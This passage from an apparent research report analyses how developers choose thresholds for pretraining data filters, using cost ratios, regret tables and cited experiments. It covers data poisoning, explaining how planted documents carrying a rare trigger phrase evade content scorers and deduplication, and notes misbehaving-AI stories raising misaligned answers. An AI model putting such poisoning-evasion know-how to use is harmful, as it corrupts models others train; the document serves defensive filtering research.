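If missed documents do no harm below 250 and the full harm from 250 up, 2,000 misses do as much damage as 10,000, so moving from lenient to the middle setting achieves nothing. The developer should choose strict if the harm is worse than 79 million over-removals, and lenient otherwise. The middle setting would look like a sensible compromise only to someone who assumed that each missed document adds to the harm.

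A developer would not find the strict setting by adjusting the threshold in small steps either. At 10,000 misses, preventing one more has no benefit, so the developer would conclude that the filter is already too strict. With a curve of this shape, the developer has to compare settings that are far apart.

The harm from each over-removal can also depend on how many pages on the subject remain. Losing half the pages on treating poisoning may do little damage if plenty are left, but losing the last hundred could erase the subject from the model. The strict setting's 80 million over-removals are more likely to eliminate all the pages on a subject, so the true break-even ratio for that move is probably above 36,800.

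The cost of each error also depends on the size of the model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that larger models benefit more from text that filters discard. Larger models may also learn more from each harmful document the filter misses, so a cost ratio measured on a small model may be wrong for a large one.

### Choosing without known costs

Few developers will be able to measure c well, but they can still limit the rate of one type of error or look for a threshold that is tolerable under any plausible ratio.

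The developer caps how much harmless text the filter may remove, then picks the threshold with the highest recall within that cap. A cap of 10 million documents gives the middle setting. *DETER* removes a fixed share of the corpus, which is a rough version of this rule.

An overall cap on the share of clean documents flagged can fail badly in particular subjects. *SynthSentry* (2026), which describes a detector for machine-written text in training data, reports that a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean documents flagged 21% of encyclopedic, legal and clinical text. Tightening the target to 1% barely helped. The developers had set the threshold on the same documents they used to fit the detector. When they set it on separate documents, the rates came close to the target. The test was small, with 30 documents per subject in each of three runs, and the encyclopedic, legal and clinical texts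 came from templates. But it suggests that developers can stay within a cap by setting the threshold on documents not used to fit the detector and checking each subject separately.

A cap also doesn't show how much harm the developer is accepting in return. To estimate this, the developer can work out the cost ratios for which the capped setting would be best. Choosing the middle setting implies that a miss is between 1,125 and 36,800 times as costly as an over-removal, which colleagues can debate more easily than a percentage of tokens.

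Chen and colleagues looked for a threshold that caused no significant drop on tests of harmless capabilities, which in effect capped lost usefulness instead of lost documents. Lost usefulness is closer to what matters to users, but measuring it requires tests sensitive enough to detect the loss, and general benchmarks often aren't.

If harm begins at a known number of missed documents, the natural rule is to keep misses below that number and, within that limit, wrongly remove as few documents as possible. Only the strict setting keeps misses under 250.

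This limit is hard to verify, since a developer might have to read 12 million kept documents to confirm that fewer than 250 harmful ones remain. It may also be unattainable. If 300 harmful documents score as low as recipes do, the filter would have to remove most of the corpus to catch them. A developer can set a minimum recall for each known kind of harmful document, in each language and format, and test the filter on examples collected independently of the scorer. That doesn't guarantee a total below 250, but it would show where the filter misses many similar documents, which is when misses are most dangerous.

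**Limiting the worst case.** The developer chooses a range of plausible cost ratios and, for each ratio, calculates every setting's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best setting for that ratio. The developer then picks the setting with the smallest maximum regret. The table gives regrets in millions of over-removals, assuming that costs are additive.

| Setting | c = 1,000 | c = 50,000 | c = 100,000 |
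|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0 | 416 | 911 |
| Middle | 1 | 25 | 120 |
| Strict | 69 | 0 | 0 |

If c lies between 1,000 and 50,000, the middle setting has the smallest maximum regret, at 25. If c could be as high as 100,000, the strict setting has the smallest, at 69. The choice therefore depends on the highest ratio the developer is willing to consider, so anyone who wants a stricter filter can get one by proposing a higher figure.

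That is a weakness, but the calculation at least shows where the disagreement matters. The choice switches from middle to strict when the upper limit passes about 73,000, so two people who propose limits of 5,000 and 50,000 would still choose the same threshold. Drummond and Holte (2005) developed a more complete method, cost curves, which plot a classifier's expected cost across the whole range of cost ratios and base rates. A developer could also include different dose-response curves among the cases, since their shape may matter more than the ratio.

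### Thresholds for the three targets

Each target needs its own threshold because targets differ in how harm grows with the number of missed documents and in the value of the text that might be wrongly removed.

| Target | How harm probably grows | Harmless text at risk | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | Separately for each fact, as more documents state it | Specialised biology and chemistry | Low, with a second stage to recover harmless documents |
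| Dispositions | With the share of harmful text, and with its timing | History, journalism, medical advice, writing about AI | High for most text, lower for the worst examples |
| Planted documents | Suddenly, at a few hundred documents | Almost any text | Little use at any practical level |

For hazardous knowledge, a developer can compare test scores directly instead of estimating a cost per document. When O'Brien and colleagues lowered their classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.0105, the score on a cloze test of hazardous biology fell by about 3.6 points and the MMLU score fell by 0.2. The lower threshold is therefore better unless a point on MMLU is worth more than 18 points on the cloze test. Using the blocklist alone reduced the cloze score by another 1.3 points and MMLU by 0.7, which is better only if an MMLU point is worth less than about 2 cloze points. These differences are small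 enough to be partly noise, but they favour the classifier with the low threshold over the blocklist alone.

A developer who wants more protection may do better to add another defence than to lower the threshold further. *DETER* describes pausing training every 50 steps to push the model away from predicting some of the removed documents. In models of about a billion parameters, an attacker who fine-tuned a filtered model on medical papers needed 0.10 million tokens to make it as good as an unfiltered model at predicting such papers. With the added suppression, the attacker needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many but still only about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. The suppression barely worsened general prediction, though the model did somewhat worse on biology questions than with filtering alone.

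The method removes the top 20% of tokens by medical score but suppresses only documents from the top 5%. This fits the cost-ratio rule. Training a model against a harmless document probably does more damage than leaving the document out, so suppression should require a higher probability of harm.

The case for a low threshold is weaker when the filter targets a model's dispositions. A few hundred scattered missed documents seem to have almost no effect, post-training can correct part of the damage, and the harmless text that a low threshold might remove may help a model handle harmful requests.

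A developer should measure the cost of a miss after post-training, as the image models trained by Friedrich and colleagues show. Before post-training, unsafe output was 20.6% for the model trained on data with 1.2% unsafe images and 16.6% for the model trained with none. The team then fine-tuned the models on safe images only, which unexpectedly made all of them less safe. Unsafe output rose by 8.7 points, to 25.3%, in the model trained without unsafe images, and by 4.4 to 6.0 points in the others. The model trained with 1.2% unsafe images therefore ended up between 25.0% and 26.6%, so the benefit of removing those images fell from 4.0 points to at most 1.3.

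Another option is to keep the flagged documents and add a comment to each. Minder and colleagues inserted short reflections, written from the point of view of a well-behaved assistant, into every document their scorer flagged and into an equal amount of harmless text. Models trained this way resisted attempts to elicit harmful answers better than a model trained on filtered data. A false positive does much less harm here than under removal, because the model still learns from the document and processes only about 53 extra tokens. The cost ratio is therefore higher, and the developer can flag far more text. Adding comments would be a poor choice for hazardous knowledge, since the model also learns whatever facts the document contains.

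**Planted documents.** Harm that begins suddenly once enough harmful documents get through would justify a very low threshold only if the scorer could recognise those documents. Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 documents that score no differently from ordinary text. At any threshold, the filter removes the same share of planted documents as of other documents. To leave fewer than 250 planted documents, it would have to remove more than three quarters of the corpus.

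A document's source can identify planted text better than its content can. If all 1,000 planted documents are among 2 million pages from recently registered sites, a page from such a site has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being planted, compared with 1 in a million for the whole corpus. Removing those pages would be worthwhile if c exceeded about 2,000. The developer could also limit how many documents any one site contributes, which would force the attacker to control more sites.

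Deduplication helps if the attacker repeats the same text. Reflection AI removed duplicate and near-duplicate sequences from Beam's corpus to reduce memorisation, and the same step would reduce a thousand copies of one planted page to a single copy. It does little harm, because the model loses only repeated text. An attacker can get around it by rewording each copy, which a language model could easily do, and the 250 documents in the 2025 experiment already differed from one another. They did share a rare phrase, so a developer could also search for unusual phrases that recur across unrelated sites.

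### Open and closed weights

A missed document does more harm in an open-weight model, because the developer can't rely on checks of users' messages and the model's answers. If such checks stop 95% of harmful uses of a closed model, a miss does a twentieth of the harm. A miss that would have been 1,000 times as bad as a wrong removal is then 50 times as bad, and the threshold for removing a document rises from about a 0.1% probability that it is harmful to about 2%.

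That calculation assumes the 95% is reliable, but attackers look for the cases that the checks fail to stop. O'Brien and colleagues expect such safeguards to reduce successful attacks without eliminating them, and argue that filtering is still useful for closed models. Someone could also steal the parameters and run the model without the checks. A developer of a closed model should therefore raise the threshold by less than the measured success of its other safeguards would suggest.

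Closed weights make less difference for planted documents, because a hidden trigger works through ordinary messages and the company may not know what to look for.

### A stricter filter in midtraining

A stricter filter, with a lower threshold, makes sense in midtraining only if harmful text gains more influence late in training than harmless text does. Midtraining covers much less text than the rest of pretraining, and harmful text may have more influence there, which both seem to favour a lower threshold. But harmless text may also have more influence at that stage. If the damage from both errors doubles, their ratio and the best threshold stay the same.

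There is some evidence that timing matters for dispositions. Stories about misbehaving AI raised the rate of misaligned answers much more when Tice and colleagues added them only near the end of training. But Minder and colleagues found that good examples can work better when they appear early. Their reflections improved choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas when included from the start of pretraining, but not when included only in midtraining. Midtraining alone was enough to improve resistance to harmful requests.

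For hazardous knowledge, the results favour a more lenient filter in midtraining, if anything. O'Brien and colleagues filtered pretraining data with the blocklist, then filtered midtraining data with either the blocklist alone or the two-stage filter. Their model scored 1.6 points lower on MMLU with the blocklist alone in midtraining than with the two-stage filter. The blocklist, the stricter of the two, lowered the hazardous score on the cloze test but raised it on the multiple-choice test. Their midtraining data included many scientific papers, so a blocklist of biological terms was bound to remove valuable text. A developer whose midtraining data is mostly mathematics and code would lose less.

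### Separate models for different users

A model's filter threshold applies to everyone who uses it, including the few specialists who need the removed text. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted users, which would change the cost ratio for both models.

Suppose 99% of the cost of removing harmless virology falls on virologists, and all of them move to the full model. Over-removal then costs a hundredth as much in the public model. If a miss used to cost 100 times as much as an over-removal, it now costs 10,000 times as much, and the public model's threshold for removing a document falls from about a 1% probability that it is harmful to 0.01%. Vetting the full model's users makes misuse less likely, so misses cost less there, and the developer may not need to filter virology from that model at all.

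The benefit of giving only trusted users the full model depends on sorting users correctly. A student, a doctor in a small clinic or a researcher in a country the developer doesn't serve may need the full model but be left with one that lacks the useful material the filter removed. The full model also becomes a valuable target for theft. With open weights, access is no longer restricted once one trusted user shares a copy.

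It also works only for knowledge. A virologist may need a model that can answer questions about dangerous viruses, but few users legitimately need one that is more likely to deceive them.
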